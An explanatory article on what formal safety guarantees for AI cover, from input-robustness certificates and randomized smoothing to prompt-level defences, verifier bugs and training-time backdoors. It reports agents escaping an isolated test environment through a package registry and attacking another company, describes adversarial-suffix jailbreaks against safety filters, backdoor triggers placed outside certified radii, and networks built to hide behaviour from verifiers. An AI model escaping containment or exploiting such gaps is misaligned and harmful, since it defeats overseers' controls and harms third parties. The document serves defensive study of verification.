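# What Formal Safety Guarantees for AI Systems Cover: Inputs, Training, Sequences of Actions and Self-Modification

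## What a formal guarantee states

A formal guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that an AI system keeps a certain property across a defined set of circumstances. The proof may be exact, or it may come with a stated probability of error. The idea comes from software engineering, where researchers have published machine-checked proofs about an operating-system kernel and a compiler. In AI, most of the work so far concerns networks that classify images. Newer work deals with training, long sequences of actions and systems that modify themselves. A proof about any one of these does not cover the others.

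Most of these systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or score highly. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts a trained model to a task or a way of behaving. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. An agent is a model with access to tools. Its output can run a program or send a message, and it receives the result as new input.

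### The five parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has an object, a property, a threat set (the circumstances the proof covers), a strength and some assumptions. A small example can illustrate all five. Suppose a controller reads two sensor values, a and b, computes the score 3a − 2b + 1, and keeps a valve shut while the score is positive. The true readings are a = 1 and b = 1. Could noise of up to 0.3 on each reading open the valve?

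The object here is the formula with its weights 3, −2 and 1. The property is that the valve stays shut, and its precise statement, "score > 0", is the specification. The threat set holds every pair of readings within 0.3 of the true ones. With no noise the score is 2. Lowering a by 0.3 reduces the score by 0.9, and raising b by 0.3 reduces it by 0.6. No permitted change reduces it more than these two together, so the score never falls below 0.5. This proof's strength is exact, and it covers infinitely many pairs of readings without testing any of them. The same calculation shows that the valve stays shut for any noise below 0.4, which is the certified radius. The assumptions, which the proof does not establish, are that the installed controller uses these weights, that the noise stays within its limit, and that the hardware adds correctly.

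Guarantees for real networks have the same parts. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's yearly competition, in which each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier of handwritten digits keeps its answer for one image under any change of up to a small amount ε. The definition of a problem has no entry for assumptions.

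A guarantee about a system that acts in the world needs more assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can relate inputs to outputs but not to outcomes, such as a person being harmed. The paper also allows guarantees of different strengths: a proof that the specification always holds, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or, if neither is achievable, an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing resources grow.

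### Four formulas

The kinds of guarantee differ mainly in what "for all" ranges over. Below, f(x; θ) is the model's output on input x with weights θ, train(D) is the weights produced by training on dataset D, and ∀ means "for all".

| What varies | The statement to prove | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | ∀ x within ε of x*: f(x; θ) = f(x*; θ) | The weights θ |
| Training data | ∀ D′ that differ from D in at most k examples: f(x; train(D′)) = f(x; train(D)) | The input x and the training procedure |
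| Sequences of actions | ∀ traces t that system S can produce: t contains no violation | The system S |
| The system itself | ∀ systems q that system p can become through accepted modifications: q has the property | The property and the rule for accepting modifications |

The inputs formula expresses robustness. In the training-data formula, an attacker tampers with examples, which is known as poisoning, and k is the attacker's poisoning budget. A trace is the ordered record of a system's actions and what it observed after each one. For self-modification, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) puts the condition on the gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The condition is that, for all p and q, if the gate approves replacing p with q, then q is a real improvement on p.

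Proving the inputs formula does not prove any of the other three. The formula takes the weights θ as given, so it does not cover how they were obtained, and it covers a single answer rather than a sequence of them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that in machine learning "safety is often equated with robustness to input perturbations". The workshop's participants found even the work on robustness narrow. Attacks on vision systems, for example, usually consist of small bounded changes to pixels, while the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls robustness often necessary for safety but not sufficient. A chatbot that gives the same dangerous answer however the user words the question, for instance, is robust but unsafe.

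### What checkers can promise

A verifier is a program that looks for the proof. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let a verifier for the inputs formula return "true", "false" or "unknown". They call it sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that soundness prevents missed violations and completeness prevents false alarms.

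Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that never approves anything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Ordinary testing is also complete. As Szász and colleagues point out, a program that searches for a bad input and approves the network if it finds none will never reject a good network, provided it searches the network as deployed. It may well approve a bad one, however. For safety, soundness is the property that matters, though a sound but incomplete verifier will leave some good systems without a certificate.

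A deterministic guarantee holds outright, while a probabilistic one comes from a procedure with a stated chance, say one in a thousand, of issuing a false certificate. This is different from claiming that the property fails on one input in a thousand. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, found no method that was both probabilistic and complete. It also found that complete methods could handle only networks of the size used for small benchmark images.

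A local guarantee covers the neighbourhood of one input x*, as in the valve example, and a global guarantee covers every input. A classifier that can give two different answers cannot be robust at every input, because it must switch between them somewhere, and a tiny change to an input at that point changes the answer. A global specification therefore has to require a different property, such as "whatever the camera shows, the commanded speed stays below the limit".

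### Tests, invariants and the universal checker

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write the safety of a program P as ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), meaning that running P on any input x for any number of steps s produces no violation. Each passed test establishes this for only one pair of x and s. A single violation is enough to show that P is unsafe, which is why attackers have the easier task. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They grant that tests support estimates of a failure rate, but only while conditions stay as they were during testing. Those conditions can change, for example if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

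*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) constructs a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since the eighteenth century, is true. The conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every test that anyone could practically run, but nobody can certify that it is safe because the conjecture is unproven.

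How can a finite proof cover infinitely many runs, then? Usually through an invariant, a property of the system's state that satisfies three conditions: it holds at the start, no single step destroys it, and it excludes a violation. Imagine an agent with a budget of $100 and a wrapper around it that refuses any purchase that would take the total above $100. The invariant is "total spent ≤ 100". At the start the total is zero. Each step either leaves the total alone or raises it to a figure the wrapper has just compared with 100. A violation would be a total above 100, which the invariant excludes. By induction the budget holds after any number of steps, for any requests from any user and whatever the model decides to buy. The argument needs the code of the wrapper and nothing about the model's weights. (Such a wrapper is a monitor, a component outside the model that can block its actions.)

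Finding an invariant takes ingenuity, and no program can do it in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then, if it finishes, does something forbidden. This program is unsafe exactly when the computation stops, so a perfect safety checker could tell whether any computation stops, which Turing proved impossible. Pérez-Acle adds that every sound checker fails to certify some safe programs not much longer than itself, and constructs one that searches for a certificate of its own safety and misbehaves if it finds one. A sound checker can never issue that certificate, so the program never misbehaves and is safe but uncertified.

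Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that classifies every program correctly, but as Kang and Kim stress, it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. It therefore does not make proving safety hopeless, as people often assume. *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes a practical approach to the halting problem, using a tool that may answer "unknown" but must never be wrong. Such a tool is sound but not complete. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also support this approach, since the hard cases turned out to be adversarial constructions rather than typical programs.

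The fact that real computers are finite does not help much either. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so a checker could in principle inspect them all, but this is infeasible for billions of bits. Pérez-Acle proves that even when programs may run only for a fixed time, a checker that is always right must take roughly that whole time on some of them.

Whether undecidability applies depends on the system being verified. It does not apply to a fixed image classifier, which performs a set number of arithmetic operations and stops. The obstacle there is computing time, because exact verification of common network types is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can become impractically long as the network grows. Undecidability does apply to agents that write and run arbitrary code, and to gates that must judge whether a modification is an improvement, for which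 Moser and colleagues prove a matching impossibility result.

### Where the risk goes after a proof

Kang and Kim argue that once a checker has accepted a proof, the remaining risk lies in the checker, the theory in which the proof is written, the definition of safety, and the match between the modelled system and the deployed one.

The checker is a program and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winning tool gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 and solved 2,637, and an early prototype gave 955.

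Checkers of written-out proofs have a better reputation, but the most prominent of them, Lean, had several bugs in its kernel, the core program that makes the final check of every proof. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, its developers fixed at least five ways to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the July 22 bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that relied on another kernel bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a formal report, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. That bug also defeated the procedure that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. An independent checker,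 nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Kumar demonstrated a proof that exploited both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda. The September release fixed three more ways to prove "False", all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of those bogus proofs.

Lean's developers note that the September bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. An AI system that writes the proof of its own safety is a clear example of an untrusted source. A second, independently written checker lowers the risk but does not remove it, as the nanoda cases show.

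The theory, meaning the axioms and rules of inference, is the least worrying of the four, because all proofs in it share the single assumption that it is consistent, and logicians have had a century to look for contradictions. But an inconsistent theory would prove every statement, including that unsafe systems are safe, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

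The definition of safety deserves more suspicion, because a proof of "no escape" rules out only what the formula counts as an escape. The formula is easy to get right for a valve or a spending limit, but Dalrymple and colleagues see no easy formula for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, since whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

A guarantee also depends on how well its formal model matches the deployment. In July 2026 agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out through its package registry. The tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but it could also be made to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim write that a proof of safety about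 the environment as modelled would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

A guarantee proved for a network's mathematical definition may not hold for the deployed network, because computers round numbers. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer working in single precision gets 0 because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and switch to hidden behaviour in only one computing environment. Every verifier they tested was sound for the network as defined mathematically but failed to bound what the deployed network did.

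Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 37% for a run of 1,000 steps.

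## Robustness certificates for a fixed model

Robustness to changed inputs is the most developed of the four guarantees. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Many defences followed, but most countered particular attacks and failed against the next. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle. When defenders trained models on examples from one-step attacks, attackers began using several steps. A defence called distillation stopped those attacks for a time, but attackers then broke it too. A certificate ends the cycle within its threat set because the proof covers every attack in the set, including those nobody has invented yet.

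Defining the threat set requires a measure of distance. An image is a list of numbers, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. Two common measures are the largest change to any single number and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A certificate for one measure can guarantee little under the other.

### Carrying an interval through a network

Bound propagation computes the range of outputs that a whole range of inputs can produce. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The neurons use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

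h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The true input is 0, noise can move it by up to 1 in either direction, and the specification is y > 0. So x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1]. Over these ranges, y is smallest when both neurons equal 1, which gives 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and largest when both equal 0, which gives 1.5. The computed range for y, [−0.5, 1.5], includes negative numbers, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

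In fact y never falls below 0.5. Both neurons could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval propagation misses this because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and discards the fact that both depend on the same input. The computed range always contains the true one, so the method is sound, but the range is often too wide to prove anything.

Branch-and-bound tightens the result by splitting the problem into cases. Here one split at x = 0 is enough. If x lies in [0, 1], then h₂ is zero, h₁ lies in [0, 1], and y lies in [0.5, 1.5]. If x lies in [−1, 0], then h₁ is zero, h₂ lies in [0, 1], and the range for y is the same. Both cases satisfy y > 0, so the property holds. On a larger network the verifier keeps splitting the undecided cases until it has proved all of them, found a counterexample or run out of time. Every ReLU neuron whose input can take either sign may need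 two cases. Fifty such neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, which is why exact verification can take so long.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so y is at least 0.5 without any splitting. The linear bounds work where the intervals failed because they are written in terms of x.

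Real networks rarely cancel so neatly, and the leading tools combine both ideas. One of them, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its lines to get the tightest bound it can and splits the problem into cases when the lines are not enough. It won the VNN-COMP competition in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and again in 2026. The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple tool that tries linear bounds and never splits. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

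### What verifiers could decide in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of them and refuted 1,182 by finding a counterexample. It left about 6% undecided. The table gives its results on six of the 24 main benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
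| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

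A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but its problems range from changing all 150,528 input values to changing a single pixel. The problems with few changes are easier because a small set of inputs stays small as it passes through the layers. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify. Transformers, the design behind language models, use an operation called attention that multiplies computed values together, and these products are hard to bound tightly with straight lines. The benchmark already uses transformers with fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and it lets each input value change by at most 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

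Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold. This may be correct, but the benchmark can't be used to detect a tool that reports properties as holding when they don't, because its designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten answers elsewhere in the competition that counted as errors.

No comparable certificate exists for a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to scale.

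Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the bounds in the quantity that training minimises, so the network learns weights that are easy to bound. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of the competition's networks classifies 83.5% of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 per value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classifies 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) puts the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under actual attack, without a proof, at 74%.

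These figures depend on the verifier as well as the network. A wider version of the 2/255 network is more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.3%. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.3% of the wide network's images and 6.6% of the other's. Nobody knows which network is more robust, because the wide one would lead by about 75% to 73% if all the images that timed out were robust.

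Verifiers are improving quickly, partly through AI. Over two months, two people at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code write vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and none of its answers counted as an error.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A different deterministic method avoids the search altogether. If a function's output can change by at most K for every unit that its input moves, K is a Lipschitz constant of the function. A positive score of f(x) then cannot reach zero until the input has moved by f(x)/K. In the valve example the score was 3a − 2b + 1, with a value of 2 at the true readings. Its Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is √(3² + 2²), about 3.61, so the certified radius is 2/3.61, or about 0.55. (The earlier figure of 0.4 limited the noise on each reading separately.)

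Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a deep network's layers gives a bound on the constant of the whole network, but this bound is usually far too large, which makes the certified radius far too small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Every layer then has a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. The networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, have one to two billion parameters. At a Euclidean radius of 1, their certified accuracy is up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models. Computing a certificate takes almost no extra work.

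Lipschitz bounds restrict a model's design. LipNeXt omits attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such bounds also suit language models poorly, because limiting how fast the output can change prevents the sharp switches of attention between tokens that some tasks need. More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5%.

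Lipschitz bounds also allow a limited kind of global guarantee. A classifier that abstains in a band around each boundary between answers can ensure that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different definite answers. Cullen and colleagues describe several methods that train networks this way.

### Taking a vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g without using any information about f's internals. To classify an input x, g runs f on many noisy copies of x and returns the most frequent answer. Each copy is made by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value.

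This gives a guarantee because the share of noisy copies that get each answer cannot change abruptly when an attacker moves x. The cloud of copies moves with x, and the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose f answers A on a share pA of the copies and any other answer B on a share of at most pB. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the worst case for A is that the copies on which f answers A all lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move, on the side that the cloud is leaving. Only a copy's position along the direction of the move then matters, so the problem is one-dimensional.

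Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations ahead of x. A move of length r brings it r/σ standard deviations closer, so A's share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). A stays ahead while the first number exceeds the second, which holds for every move shorter than

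r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so r is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. An attacker who moves the input exactly that far can at most lower A's share to one half and raise B's to one half.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for estimating it. The procedure uses a small batch of noisy copies to identify the leading answer, then a second batch, typically of 10,000 to 100,000 copies, to calculate a lower limit for pA that is correct with a chosen probability. It then takes pB to be at most 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA).

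The number of samples limits the certified radius even for a perfect classifier. If f labels all 10,000 noisy copies as A and the permitted chance of error is one in a thousand, the lower limit for pA is 0.9993 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.60. If it labels all of 100,000 copies as A, the radius rises only to 1.91. The certificate also applies only to g, so anyone who deploys the original model f without the vote has no guarantee.

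A larger radius needs more noise, and at σ = 0.5 the standard deviation is half the range from black to white. Ordinary classifiers fail on images this noisy. Training on noisy images helps but can lower accuracy on clean ones. A popular alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem does not depend on what happens after the noise is added. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made image generator as the denoiser and reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on the worst of these images and reported a new best result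 on ImageNet.

For an ImageNet picture, a certificate with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 gives good protection against large changes to a few pixels but very little against slight changes to all of them. At the usual resolution, the picture has 150,528 values. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 can change a single value by half its range, or change every value by 0.0013, a third of one brightness step. Cullen and colleagues prove the general rule that a certificate in one distance measure carries over to another, but its radius may shrink by a factor that grows with the number of input values.

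### What counts as a nearby prompt

Text has no obvious counterpart to a slight change in an image's brightness. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two requests for the same thing may share no words at all. Checking every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* concludes that verification needs a set of prompts with some structure that a proof can use. Each method for prompts uses its own set.

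One choice is to work with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Ladner and colleagues include one such benchmark, safeNLP, with two small classifiers, one that detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical questions. The designers took a sentence, produced variants with typing errors, changed words and full paraphrases, computed an embedding for each variant and drew the smallest box around them in 30 dimensions. A verifier then had to show that every point in the box gets the same classification. The best tools decided all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. A refutation may rest on a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence, and a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

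Erase-and-check protects against attacks in which someone adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a fixed number d. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. If the filter recognises a harmful request P on its own, no suffix of up to d tokens can get P through, because one of the versions checked is P itself. This proof doesn't require access to the filter's weights.

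That proof does not establish whether the filter recognises P. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) adds that the theorem gives no guarantee when none of the shortened versions matches a plainly harmful prompt, as happens when someone rewords the whole request. Checking every shortened version can also cause more harmless prompts to be rejected. With d = 20 the filter runs 21 times, and if it wrongly flags 1% of texts it may reject up to 21% of harmless prompts. Covering tokens inserted anywhere, not just at the end, takes far more computation, because a prompt of 100 tokens has more than 10²⁰ versions with up to 20 tokens missing.

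SmoothLLM applies the voting idea to characters. It makes N copies of the prompt, replaces a random share of the characters in each, runs the language model on all of them and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate, which covers a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix. The certificate assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change. The suffix length, k and the share of characters replaced determine the probability α that a single copy no longer triggers the harmful behaviour. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that at least half the copies are harmless. With nine copies and α = 0.8, that chance is 98%. With α = 0.4 it is only 27%, so voting makes a harmless result less likely if most copies still trigger the harmful behaviour.

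The certificate cannot check its assumption about the attacker's text. The assumption was reasonable for the near-gibberish strings that automated attacks produced when SmoothLLM appeared, since these tend to stop working after a few characters change. But a harmful request in ordinary English survives a few typing errors as well as any other English does. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the all-or-nothing assumption with a probability ε, set from data, that the attack still works after k changes. This is more realistic, but a probability measured on known attacks may not hold for new ones. The guarantee therefore loses the main advantage of certificates for images, which do not depend on the particular attack. Both methods also evaluate one prompt at a time, so neither covers a request spread over several turns of conversation.

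Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that, under certain assumptions, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot make every prompt safe. They assume that prompts form a connected space, with no gaps between one prompt and another, and that each prompt has a risk score that varies continuously and lies below a threshold for some prompts and above it for others. They also assume that the wrapper is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and that it leaves safe prompts, those below the threshold, unchanged. Under these assumptions, some prompt with a score exactly at the threshold also passes through unchanged.

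Suppose, for example, that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's risk equals its number, and prompts below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper leaves safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, and because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. A single borderline prompt poses little danger. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, the proof requires an extra condition, that risk rises faster near the border than the wrapper can reduce it.

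Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, so any doubts concern the assumptions. Real prompts are discrete strings. The paper's version for finite sets shows only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must rewrite some different prompts to the same text, which is desirable for harmful prompts. The theorem does not cover blocklists, output filters, human review, safety training or any system that may refuse a prompt, such as erase-and-check.

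### Stable answers can be wrong

All these certificates have the same specification, that the model's answer does not change. The certified radius is therefore the distance to the nearest change of answer. Cullen and colleagues point out that papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is the same only if the current answer is right. A model may mistake a lorry for a ship just as stably as it recognises a real ship.

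An extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input. Its answer is the same for every input, with an expectation of 0.75, meaning that three in four noisy copies receive that answer. Putting pA = 0.75 and pB = 0.25 into the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.34 for every input. Every prediction is therefore certified, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right one time in ten.

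Certified accuracy excludes certified answers that are wrong, which is possible because test images come with labels. Inputs in actual use have no labels, so the operator of a model with a certified accuracy of 71% cannot tell whether a particular certified answer is correct.

An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the border between two answers and has a certified radius of 0.9. An attacker who moves it by 2, straight across the border, leaves it at distance 1 on the other side, where it may get a certified radius of 0.9 for the wrong answer. Nothing in the certificate distinguishes it from a clean image. Altered images may tend to lie closer to a border and so have smaller radii, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical backing and consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal.

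Publishing certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who knows that the certified radius is 0.9 can skip changes smaller than that, since none would work, and try only larger ones. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Changes outside the distance measure

Some harmless changes that a person would hardly notice are very large when measured by pixel distance. For example, if a 32 × 32 greyscale picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √1,024, or 32, well beyond any radius discussed above. Small rotations have a similar but smaller effect, and Cullen and colleagues note that ordinary distance-based certificates are unlikely to cover them.

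Certificates for such changes exist, but they need their own threat sets. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of randomized smoothing for rotation and translation. VNN-COMP has a benchmark on camera movement in a room, where the input set contains the images that a slightly moved camera would record. Three tools decided 99 of its 100 problems. However, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which is smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera.

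Another benchmark puts an image generator in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. The generator produces slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier checks the two networks as one. Six tools decided all 72 problems. Including the generator extends the method to changes that no simple formula describes, but the proof covers only the slants that the generator can produce. How well these match real handwriting has to be tested empirically.

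### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Rounding can undermine a proof even if nobody has tampered with the network. The order in which a program adds numbers can affect the last digits of the sum, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on two machines. If a proof leaves a margin of 0.00001 and rounding can shift the score by 0.0001, the installed network may still violate the specification.

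The competition's organisers have had to make rules for this. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that met the conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of standard software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but another tool's proof that the property holds does not count as an error. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that borderline cases will still depend on numerical details.

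For ordinary networks, a verifier can allow for rounding error by requiring a margin larger than the possible error, or by rounding its own bounds outwards at each step so that they always contain the computer's result. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, keeps its bounds valid for rounded arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, though only for the arithmetic that it models. A simple margin would not help with the networks that Szász and colleagues built, because these turn a tiny rounding difference into a complete change of behaviour. Such networks do not arise by accident, so the risk depends partly on who controlled the training.

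### Attackers who really are bounded

Defenders of certificates can reply that none of this contradicts the theorem. Cullen and colleagues agree that the model's answer will not change if an attacker is known to stay within the certified distance, in the measure that the certificate uses. They also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. They argue for this prediction about users' behaviour but do not measure it.

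Whether the bound is realistic depends on the application. Engineers can measure the physical limits of noise in a sensor, so a certificate there gives the protection users expect. A website that accepts any uploaded picture has no such limit. A certificate still has some value for the website because it rules out the smallest and least visible attacks, but an attacker can make larger ones.

A certificate can also prove that a network's outputs are correct by a stated standard, not only that they are stable. The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, using five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Their specifications state which advice is acceptable across whole ranges of flight situations, and a proof shows that the networks' advice meets them. Of the 186 problems, the property holds in 139 and fails in 47, and three tools decided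 all of them. Engineers can write these specifications because they can define good advice in terms of the five inputs. Nobody can write a similar definition for a photograph of a lorry, so image certificates instead require the answer to stay the same. Both kinds of proof cover one fixed set of weights and no longer apply when the weights change.

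## Why a robustness result does not vouch for training

Anyone can check a robustness certificate without knowing who trained the model. This is convenient for buyers, but the proof is just as valid for weights that an attacker prepared. The main worry is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour built in during training and set off later by a particular input, the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and a trainer who runs the whole process has several other ways to do it.

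### A trigger outside the certified radius

Suppose a company buys a road-sign classifier that takes pictures of the usual ImageNet size. A verifier has proved that, for every picture in the company's test set, no change within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 alters the answer. But the trainer taught the model to answer "speed limit 100" whenever a certain yellow square, 32 pixels wide, appears in the picture.

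The square covers 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If it changes each value by 0.5, the altered picture lies √(3,072 × 0.25), about 27.7, from the original. That is more than fifty times the certified radius, so the proof covers no pictures that contain the square, and on all the pictures it does cover, the model behaves as it would without the exception. The certificate is true, but anyone can still control the model's answer with a yellow sticker. The company makes a mistake only if it takes the absence of small harmful changes as evidence that nobody planned a large one.

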